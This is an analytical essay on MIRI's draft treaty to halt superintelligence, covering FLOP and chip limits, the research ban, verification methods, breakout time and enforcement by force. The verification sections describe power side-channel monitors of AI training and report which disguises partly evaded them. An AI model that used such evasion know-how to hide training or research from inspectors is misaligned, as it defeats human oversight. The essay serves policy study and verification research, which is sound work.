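The treaty's first article forbids countries to build superintelligence or let anyone within their borders build it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors couldn't safely test for that ability, so the later articles restrict things they can count or look for: the FLOP used to train a model, the number of chips in one place, and certain kinds of research. If a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, the treaty presumes that it is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove its intent.

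### Limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if it continues the training of an existing model | Banned |

For a run that needs approval, the developer must hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and estimate the FLOP the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. A French startup that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need a Chinese official's signature. The developer can use only training methods from a whitelist kept by the treaty's technical body, which can also examine the model during training and order a stop if the model shows worrying abilities.

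The technical body can make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars and medical technology, and some of these could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China can each veto an exception.

People could keep using the models they already have. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone could download many of them, so governments couldn't take them back. Governments could still stop people from improving them much, which is the purpose of the lower limit on further training. ChatGPT would keep working but stay about as capable as it was when the treaty took effect.

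### Sixteen chips

Anyone could own up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to place every larger cluster in a facility that they had declared and inspectors could visit. Large data centres would not have to move or change owners. Owners of smaller clusters above that limit might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked the chips from production to installation.

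Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. To work out what such a cluster could do, Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen chips then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶, and the time they need to reach 10²² FLOP is:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or just over seven days

A secret project with 16 chips could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in a week, but it would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Splitting the work into many runs that each stay below 10²² FLOP wouldn't save any time.

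Ten clusters of 16 chips, working together perfectly, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days. The treaty therefore treats chips that share a training job as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings, and bans research into methods for training across scattered sites.

The 16-chip limit is a compromise. A lower limit would slow secret training, but governments would have to find much smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think finding 100,000 chips in one place is easy, but finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They suggest the limit might have to fall to eight.

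### How they chose the FLOP limits

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They limit training FLOP instead, which a developer can estimate in advance. They considered models trained with about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 safe with the methods of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and they set the upper limit slightly below that to leave some room for better methods. The lower limit is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, and models trained with 10²² FLOP had seemed harmless.

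They call these numbers guesses. The upper limit was strict by the standards of 2025, since dozens of models had already crossed it without causing a catastrophe. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. It made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

### Why the treaty bans research too

The limits only work if a given number of FLOP keeps producing roughly the same capability. If methods go on improving threefold a year, the time until a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today needs only 10²² is:

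log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

The same 16 unmonitored chips would become more useful every year:

| Years of progress | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

Soon after the fourth year, anyone with 16 chips could train the banned model in about a week without asking permission. Governments could lower the FLOP limits to match, but they would also have to lower the chip limit. To keep the secret project waiting two years, they would have to cut it from 16 chips to fewer than two after two years, and to less than one after three. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so inspectors would have to start monitoring home computers in the fourth or fifth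 year.

This is why Scher and colleagues think a compute cap fails without a research ban. Their draft restricts research that would:

- make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- let people train AI outside monitored facilities or evade the FLOP limits;
- improve the manufacture of AI chips;
- produce faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

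A research ban could help a great deal even if some banned research continued. If methods improved by 50% a year instead of threefold, the hundredfold saving would take about eleven years, or about twenty-five at 20% a year.

### Earlier drafts

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but no research ban. Countries would meet at least once a year to review the limit as methods improved. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the sketch on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is much closer to the November 2025 draft.

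| | 2023 compute-cap treaty | Book's sketch | November 2025 draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight begins at | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Runs between the two limits | Developers must show that they follow safety rules | Approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
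| Existing models above the cap | Nobody may own or use them | People may use them, with limits on further training | People may use them, with limits on further training |
| Unmonitored chips | No number; countries report large concentrations | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Up to 16 H100-equivalents |
| Research ban | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can change the limits | A yearly conference, and later an international agency | A 15-member council, by majority | The United States and China, each with a veto |

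If countries reviewed the 2023 cap every year and lowered both of its limits by two-thirds each time to keep it up to date, oversight would begin at about 10¹⁹ FLOP after a little over four years. One H100 can do that much computation in under three hours, and a home computer with a tenth of its speed can do it in a little over a day. Regulators would have to supervise an enormous number of people, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

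Miotti also counts only operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now train large models mostly with shorter numbers, so a company could argue that hardly any of its computation counted. The later drafts close this loophole by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses.

His treaty is stricter in other ways. It bans human-level AI, however few FLOP it takes, and would have made it illegal to own or use GPT-4. That might have been possible in 2023, when one company held the model on its own computers, but it would be far harder now that people all over the world have copies of models above the cap.

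The November draft has tighter rules for medium-sized runs than the book's sketch. The sketch has no whitelist, and it lets a developer start if the agency doesn't answer in time, although the agency can extend the deadline. The November draft requires a signature. This is safer if inspectors are overworked or slow, but it lets either superpower block ordinary research in any member country.

In a footnote to its sketch, MIRI says the limit of 16 chips is twice the number the book calls clearly safe, but that 16 is probably safe "for some time yet". MIRI also admits on the same website that its staff aren't policy experts and may have made "some foolish mistakes".

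### Does FLOP measure danger?

FLOP measures how much computation went into a model, not what the model can do. DeepSeek-V3 was near the state of the art in August 2025, although its training used less than a third of the FLOP that GPT-4's did in 2023. A cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed it. But a large model for a narrow scientific purpose could exceed the cap and threaten no one.

Models can also improve without more training. OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, gets better answers by doing more computation on each question, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of large training runs may be starting to change. A new way of prompting an old model could also make it much better at some tasks. Their commentary would extend the research ban to methods for running models, but the treaty article lists only methods for training them. The technical body would have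 to decide whether the article also covers methods for running them.

Scher and colleagues cite several critics of FLOP limits but call a full discussion beyond the scope of their paper. That is a significant gap, because the limit on chips and the argument for the research ban both rely on FLOP as a measure. Testing models after training is the obvious alternative, but it may come too late. A crude limit that forbids many harmless models looks reasonable to someone who expects a single mistake to kill everyone, but much worse to someone who thinks people could recover from most mistakes.

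### Science and speech

Member states would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching banned research. A professor who showed her students a new and much cheaper way to train general-purpose AI could break the law, even if she had worked it out herself with pencil and paper.

Scher and colleagues base this on the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning secret from the moment someone produces it. It is unclear whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

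Another of their precedents, US controls on encryption, is less encouraging. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption as a munition and used export rules to limit how private companies developed it. Encryption now protects ordinary people's messages and bank accounts, so a government that restricts mathematics for security reasons can hold back something that makes people safer. The 1975 Asilomar conference is a more encouraging example, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA while other experiments continued.

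Scher and colleagues hope that the ban would do negligible harm outside AI but accept that it might have to be "somewhat broad" within the field. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Many of those people would need to know whether their work was still legal, and that could change because the technical body can redraw the boundary.

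The ban could even slow alignment research, which the halt is supposed to give people time for. If a researcher invented another method like RLHF during the halt, she couldn't use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body whitelisted it, and the body might refuse because the method also made AI more capable.

The treaty would leave a lot of room for smaller alignment experiments, as long as their methods didn't count as restricted research. For example, each 30-minute training run by Anthropic's automated researchers took about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if the chip was an H100, roughly 1/5,000 of the threshold for monitoring.

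### AI that needs few chips

Today's models learn from vastly more text than any person could read. Scher and colleagues take this as a sign that far more efficient ways of learning exist. If someone found one, a dangerous AI might need so few chips that the FLOP limits would hardly matter. It could be a better version of today's methods or a different approach, such as copying the wiring of the brain or writing explicit rules for reasoning. Scher and colleagues expect these different approaches to need far less computation and admit that the agreement "would not be robust to their success".

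They therefore define AI very broadly, so that researchers can't escape the treaty by renaming their work. They admit that the definition may be broad enough to include a spellchecker. A narrower definition would exempt more harmless software but leave more routes to superintelligence open.

Critics can fairly use this to argue that a compute cap offers no permanent protection. Still, all the leading models of the past few years came from methods that need large numbers of chips, and a treaty that blocked those methods would at least force developers to find others. The research ban would have to cover these other methods, and it would be hardest to enforce there because a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to develop them.

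### Is the plan already out of date?

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that their proposal would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today". They repeated the claim word for word in a conference version published in July 2026, though they may have finished that text months earlier. In both versions they warn that the plan could become less effective if governments delay.

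The cap's margin for better methods has probably gone. DeepSeek-V3 took three times as many FLOP as the cap allows, but at the threefold rate, one year's progress makes up that difference, so a new model trained at the cap could probably match it by now. This is not an emergency, because DeepSeek-V3 was not a threat to humanity. Governments could lower the cap to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP before signing and keep the newest methods off the whitelist for declared runs.

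Models already in use are a bigger problem. The draft focuses on training, and Scher and colleagues accept that restricting training won't be enough once an AI can "substantially automate" AI development. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to require controls on use.

That judgement is much harder to defend at the end of 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has doubled in speed, and help from AI is the main reason. Today's models still can't run a research programme alone, as the rejection of Claude Opus 4.8's two papers suggests. But Scher and colleagues don't say how much automation counts as substantial, and doubling a leading company's speed seems like enough. If AI help also doubled the speed at which training methods improve, the hundredfold saving would take about two years instead of four.

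The treaty would forbid a company to use either its staff or its models for banned research. One of the simplest ways to block forbidden training is for inspectors to connect chips with slow cables, because with today's methods chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one. But those cables wouldn't stop an AI from looking for better training methods, since that AI is a finished model and could run on them. It would still need to test its ideas, but some useful tests fit on a single chip.

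According to MIRI's summary, the draft treaty would require a facility to shut down if inspectors can't confirm that its chips aren't doing prohibited training or research. Governments could avoid a shutdown by monitoring what people ask the strongest models to do, or by withdrawing those models and leaving only weaker ones in use. Companies already look for customers who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough that monitoring is. AI research would be harder to recognise, because so much of it looks like ordinary programming. Anthropic's 14-day ban on using a new frontier model for capabilities research is a small control on how models are used.

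Nobody could withdraw the models that people have already downloaded. But sixteen unmonitored chips can run only a limited number of copies, and AI companies keep many of their strongest models on their own computers, where governments could still restrict them.

The draft treaty is probably no longer sufficient, even if it was in November 2025. A version with a lower cap and strict controls on the strongest models might be enough, but it would partly break the promise that people could keep the AI they already have. The treaty exempts whatever models exist on the day it takes effect, so each more capable model that companies release before then makes the exemption more dangerous.

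## Could cheating be detected?

American and Chinese leaders wouldn't give up better AI just because the other side promised to do the same. A halt therefore needs verification, so that each country can check that the others comply. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, keep them at known sites and monitor how they are used. They would also check that people had stopped doing banned research. They would have a good chance of catching a large secret project, because it needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. A small one is much harder to find, and the best methods for checking how chips are used have hardly been tried outside the laboratory.

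### Finding the chips that already exist

Governments would first require owners to report every cluster above the treaty's limit of 16 chips. They would then compare the reports with the sales records of chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell, and send inspectors wherever the two didn't match. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying people to hand over chips, including broken ones that someone might repair.

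That could work for companies and universities. Catching a government that hides its own chips is harder, and other countries would have to rely on satellites, spies and informants. Electricity use is their best clue. One H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues would also inspect aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to make sure nobody had turned one into a data centre.

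The table shows how quickly these clues weaken as clusters get smaller. The power column is 700 watts times the number of chips, and the other figures come from the draft's appendix.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding the cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 |
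| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Year 2 |

Satellites are very useful for finding sites with 10,000 chips or more, less reliable at 1,000, and no help below that. Inspectors looking for 100 chips would depend on sales records, informants and undercover police.

The deadlines make sense because governments should find each cluster of 10,000 chips or fewer by about the time it could finish a banned run. But they conflict with the treaty's 120-day deadline for declaring every cluster above the limit. A country could follow the appendix's schedule and still breach the treaty for about twenty months.

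Smuggled chips are the biggest known gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so inspectors who found 500,000 wouldn't know whether they had found all of them or only half. Many of those chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors could find them easily. But switched-off chips use no power and give off no heat, so satellites can't find a stockpile in a warehouse.

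Governments have long used most of these methods for arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. No one has tested whether the same methods can find something as small and common as a computer chip.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could watch the few plants involved and follow each chip through packaging and assembly until someone installed it at a declared site. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

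There is a precedent for monitoring factories in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which for thirteen years let inspectors stand at the gates of former missile plants, weigh the larger vehicles that came out and sometimes x-ray them. A missile is much easier to recognise from outside than a chip, but inspectors inside a factory could identify today's AI chips by their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

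TSMC is in Taiwan, which China doesn't accept as a state that could sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues would handle this by copying an arrangement from nuclear power, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

They also admit that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Foreign inspectors could monitor its factories if China let them in, but this would depend on China's cooperation much more than monitoring TSMC and ASML would. Export controls like the ones Amodei wants may slow the supply chain's development, but they also give China more reason to build it.

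### Keeping chips at known sites

Once governments had found the chips, they would keep a register of each cluster's location, type and serial numbers and update it every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Nobody could write off a broken chip until inspectors had certified its destruction. Inspectors would use cameras and tamper-evident seals for much of the routine monitoring, as the IAEA does with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world.

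If someone had credible evidence of a secret site, the treaty would allow a challenge inspection. The country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and during that time officials could search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

This part of the draft has a serious weakness, because the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of the council that runs the treaty, and those two countries would be its only members at first, each with a veto. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that other countries can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating, as they do with nuclear inspections. A veto would therefore draw suspicion to the building, even though its contents stayed hidden.

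The draft also allows less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, in exchange for more automated monitoring. Generals would find that easier to accept, but a military base is also an obvious place for a secret project.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors at a declared site would have to tell whether its chips were running an old model, which the treaty allows, or training a new one. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of equipment that could help:

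- security features inside the chips, which record what each chip has done;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure something physical, such as power use.

Records inside the chip could be the most precise, but the company or government under inspection controls the chip and might tamper with them. Inspectors could attach their own sensors to existing hardware. They could also use computers they trust to rerun samples of an operator's declared work, and check that the declared work accounts for all the power the site used.

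In 2026 researchers began testing such sensors on real chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. They recorded the current in five-second stretches while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of computing. A program that looked for patterns in the current could tell training, ordinary use and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen. Training stands out because the chip regularly stops to adjust the model's numbers, which causes a brief dip in power that doesn't occur when a finished model is running.

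They then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. The program detected at least 99% of the attempts for three of the four disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised that figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, which would hold back even a cheat who avoided detection.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the H200's current while it did only permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different, so he didn't have to guess how someone might cheat. The method caught at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 periods of hidden training, usually within a few seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

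One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, since a large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. The method's reliance on the original recording is a worse problem. If the operator secretly runs some training while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign that something is wrong. Kimpson's model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

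A whole data centre needs a different method, because it's hard to put a probe on every chip. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls. This rhythm drifts as individual chips slow down, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a sonar technique for following a drifting signal. With a single power meter, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. Only one of the eight disguises they tried defeated the method for long. It hid up to 73% of five-minute stretches, but the method still detected at least 87% of those runs within a day, and in small experiments the disguise made training take roughly two to four times as much compute.

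They tested all this only on simulated power data, though. The meter also detects the rhythm of training, so other work with a similar rhythm sets it off.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The inspector's equipment computes a short code from all the data that goes in or out, and the code would change if the data did. If asked later, the operator has to show that the declared work matches the codes.

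These methods are promising for catching a large new training run. They are much less useful for catching someone who uses a finished model to do banned research. Scher and colleagues expect this problem to get harder as models become more capable.

### Checking that research has stopped

To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview people who formerly worked on restricted topics and track where they were employed. They would place auditors inside organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research. They would also check the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest secret research.

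Detecting cheating may be manageable because few people know how to build the most capable models. David Luan, who ran Amazon's research lab for advanced AI, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the enormous amount of compute needed to develop one. Governments could also pay these people to do other work. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so they wouldn't sell their skills.

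The treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. To see why this works better against large projects, suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 people, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

With ten people, the chance of detection is only about 10%. These figures overstate the inspectors' chances, because a government would choose loyal or frightened people, and their decisions wouldn't be independent. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes and interviews are close to ready, but that nobody knows how effective they would be. A loyal employee may never talk, and a good liar may get through an interview.

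Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would notice a project with many researchers and chips. They are less sure it would notice one that needs only a few people and ordinary computers, which makes the research ban the hardest part of the system to check.

AI could further weaken detection through interviews and whistleblowers. If agents replaced most of a secret project's researchers, inspectors would have fewer people to interview and fewer people might come forward. The chips needed to run the agents might expose the project, unless it ran them in a declared data centre and hid its work among permitted work.

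### Breakout time

Inspections can also fail because a government openly breaks the halt. It could expel the inspectors, seize the country's data centres and start training. Breakout time is how long it would then need to build the forbidden system, which is also how long everyone else would have to stop it.

MIRI's treaty leaves the chips in place, so its breakout time could be short. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a government that seized 100,000 H100s could do a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about three hours, and a run a thousand times larger in about four months. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, or whether compute would be enough without new research, so we can't infer from these figures how soon one would exist. But they suggest that other countries might have only months to respond.

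If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, breakout time might grow to a decade or more, because anyone cheating would first have to rebuild the industry, and the construction would be hard to hide. But destruction would also end nearly all large-scale use of AI, including in medicine and science. Scher and colleagues believe governments can track chips and check how people use them, so they don't think the longer warning clearly justifies that loss.

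That choice depends on how well monitoring works, and on whether other countries would act within a few months of a breakout. Some measures would lengthen the breakout time without destroying anything. The treaty lets governments limit how many new AI chips factories make each year, and fit existing chips with remote off switches. Slow cables between chips would also help, because a government would have to replace them before training a large model.

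Neither approach does much about a hidden stockpile of chips. Destroying every declared chip would leave the undeclared ones intact, and whoever held them might then have the only large AI computer in the world.

### How long would the technology take to build?

Most researchers who work on verification think it can be done but that the technology isn't ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote that many of the ideal solutions were "not yet technologically feasible", though inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for that. Baker and colleagues concluded that, without much more research, a determined state could probably get around all the technical methods. They also considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their long-term optimism doesn't extend to a cluster of 16 chips.

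*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rated an agreement to regulate what data centres compute as not verifiable at the time but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That estimate assumed that people would learn to train large models across scattered sites and that training methods would improve fast, both of which would make cheating harder to detect. The paper isn't entirely independent of MIRI, because Scher is one of its many co-authors.

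In a 2024 report, Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security estimated that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues, who rely on this estimate, had seen no significant progress by November 2025 and thought development would still take that long. Adding the new security to existing chips might take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven. That is longer than the one or two years Alexander reported for Plan A's monitoring technology. All these estimates assume that somebody is working hard on the problem.

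The sensor tests are real progress since then, because they show that an outsider can learn a lot about what a chip is doing without trusting its owner. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that the rules can be verified, but Amodo has an interest in that conclusion, having hosted the H200 for both tests. A test on one chip on a bench, or in a simulation, is still far from a system that China and the United States would trust with their security.

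Inspectors also need to check a company's or government's computers without learning its secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran tests on each other's private data without revealing it. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models today, but he wouldn't rely on current versions to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break them. He expects a more robust system to take a few years.

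The halt in MIRI's treaty could begin before the verification technology was ready, because any data centre that inspectors couldn't check would have to shut down, and it is easy to confirm that a building is using no power. But people would lose much of the AI they use today until the technology was ready. Switching off declared chips also wouldn't help inspectors find hidden ones. For that, they would still depend on sales records, satellites and people willing to talk.

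## Would the halt be enforced by military force?

Yudkowsky and MIRI would have governments use military force against a country caught cheating if nothing else worked. In the 2023 TIME essay, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, other governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that made large training runs less likely. He ranked preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear war.

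### What Yudkowsky meant

The reaction was quick and often hostile. A reporter asked about the essay at a White House press briefing, and VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten countries with nuclear weapons if they kept developing AI.

Two days after the essay came out, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk was that the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He still supported the taboo against using them first. This fits the essay, which proposes an airstrike but does not propose a nuclear one. VICE's headline is more accurate than its story, because the essay does treat nuclear war as the lesser evil.

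Yudkowsky also said he didn't expect governments to adopt the policy. He called it a horrible last resort and had spent twenty years trying to create other options.

Some readers described the essay as a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered that every law is backed by force, since people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. He said an effective treaty may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thought it more honest to state these consequences than to hide them, because critics could then argue that the treaty wasn't worth it.

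The difference between enforcing a law and attacking people became more urgent in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. About two years earlier, the suspect had joined an online forum run by the campaign group PauseAI, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of his roughly 34 messages explicitly called for violence. Mowshowitz writes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that most prominent people who fear extinction from AI have for years condemned all violence except the force a state needs to enforce its laws.

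Yudkowsky condemned such attacks in an essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wants force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so that anyone can stay safe by obeying a known rule, and a firebomb does not meet that standard. He also argues that private violence couldn't work. If Altman disappeared, OpenAI would replace him, and if one company collapsed, others would buy its chips. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death, and preventing it would take a rule that applies everywhere, which only governments can enforce.

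A commenter under the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always punish predictably. The commenter argued that governments often use force capriciously, and that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, Parliament was the side defending established rules. This objection matters more between countries than within them. A coalition might give plenty of warning before bombing a country that had never signed the treaty, but the country could fairly say that it was obeying a threat rather than a law. Yudkowsky's standard requires only that the country can see the strike coming and avoid it, not that it consents.

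### From complaint to airstrike

MIRI's draft treaty puts many steps before a strike. In the text by Scher and colleagues, a dispute between members could escalate like this:

1. A country that suspects a breach complains to the other country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation isn't good enough, the treaty's council examines the evidence and can call for an inspection.
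3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware and call for sanctions.
4. Other countries can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council.
5. They can sabotage the project with cyberattacks or seize its chips.
6. They can destroy the hardware by military force.

Treaty members would impose export controls on countries outside the treaty from the start, refusing to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. The draft treaty reserves the last two steps, which it calls "Protective Actions", as a last resort, but a government could skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

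Under the draft, an attacker can't use the attack to change a government, take territory or seize resources, and must stop once the danger is over. The attacker must also publish a statement that names its targets and explains what would end the attack. Members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules, so a member would have to accept the bombing of a data centre on its own soil. Few governments seem likely to keep that promise.

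Any member may attack if it has "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence. The council reviews the attack only afterwards. The council's decisions need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either country could block a formal finding that it had abused the rule.

A country couldn't escape the halt by leaving the treaty. It would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit this would be difficult in practice. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

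### How a threat could prevent a strike

Yudkowsky hopes that a clear threat would make a strike unnecessary. A government would have no reason to spend billions of dollars on a secret data centre that it expected to lose before training finished, but it would have to believe the threat. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he imagines American and Chinese diplomats telling North Korea that they are terrified, and that they will destroy its data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down.

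He thinks vague warnings are dangerous because they let governments misjudge each other. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic language as a sign that it would back down. Saddam Hussein may have similarly misread the United States before invading Kuwait in 1990.

In his notes on the TIME essay, Yudkowsky uses Russia as an example. Russia might threaten to answer any attack on its data centre with nuclear weapons, assuming that this would deter the allies. If the allies believed that the data centre could kill everyone, they would bomb it anyway, starting a war that neither side wanted. The allies could prevent this only by convincing Russia in advance that they would attack. Yudkowsky points out that this would be true even if the data centre were harmless, because the allies would act on what they believed.

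Another reason to write the threat into the treaty, according to Scher and colleagues, is that its terms can then define when force is allowed and when it has to stop. Similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit.

The threat of military force has to deter governments that don't fear extinction, since those that do would hardly need threatening. The governments without that fear also have the most to gain by cheating. Suppose one of them thinks superintelligence would be worth a hundred times what the project costs. If it sees a 10% chance of finishing before anyone bombs the data centre, it still expects to get back ten times what it spends. The threat would stop that government only if an attack before the project finished seemed almost certain.

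The countries making the threat must also be frightened enough to carry it out, and better treaty wording can't create that fear. MIRI says on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book that it designed its treaty for a world whose leaders already recognize the danger. If the leaders making the threat have doubts, another government may guess that they would back down when it mentions its nuclear weapons.

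### When would a strike be worth the risk?

If the only aim is to save as many living people as possible, a strike makes sense when:

chance the facility leads to extinction × chance the strike prevents it × world population > added chance of nuclear war × deaths in that war

The first term is the probability that the facility builds a superintelligence, multiplied by the probability that this superintelligence would then kill everyone. People who feel certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone can still be very unsure whether the facility would build one.

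For illustration, suppose that a facility has a 50% chance of building superintelligence and that bombing it has a 50% chance of preventing extinction, because in the other half of cases the project would recover or someone else would build the same thing. Suppose also that the world has 8 billion people and that a full nuclear war would kill 5 billion of them.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is 95% likely to kill everyone would expect the strike to save:

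0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 1.9 billion lives

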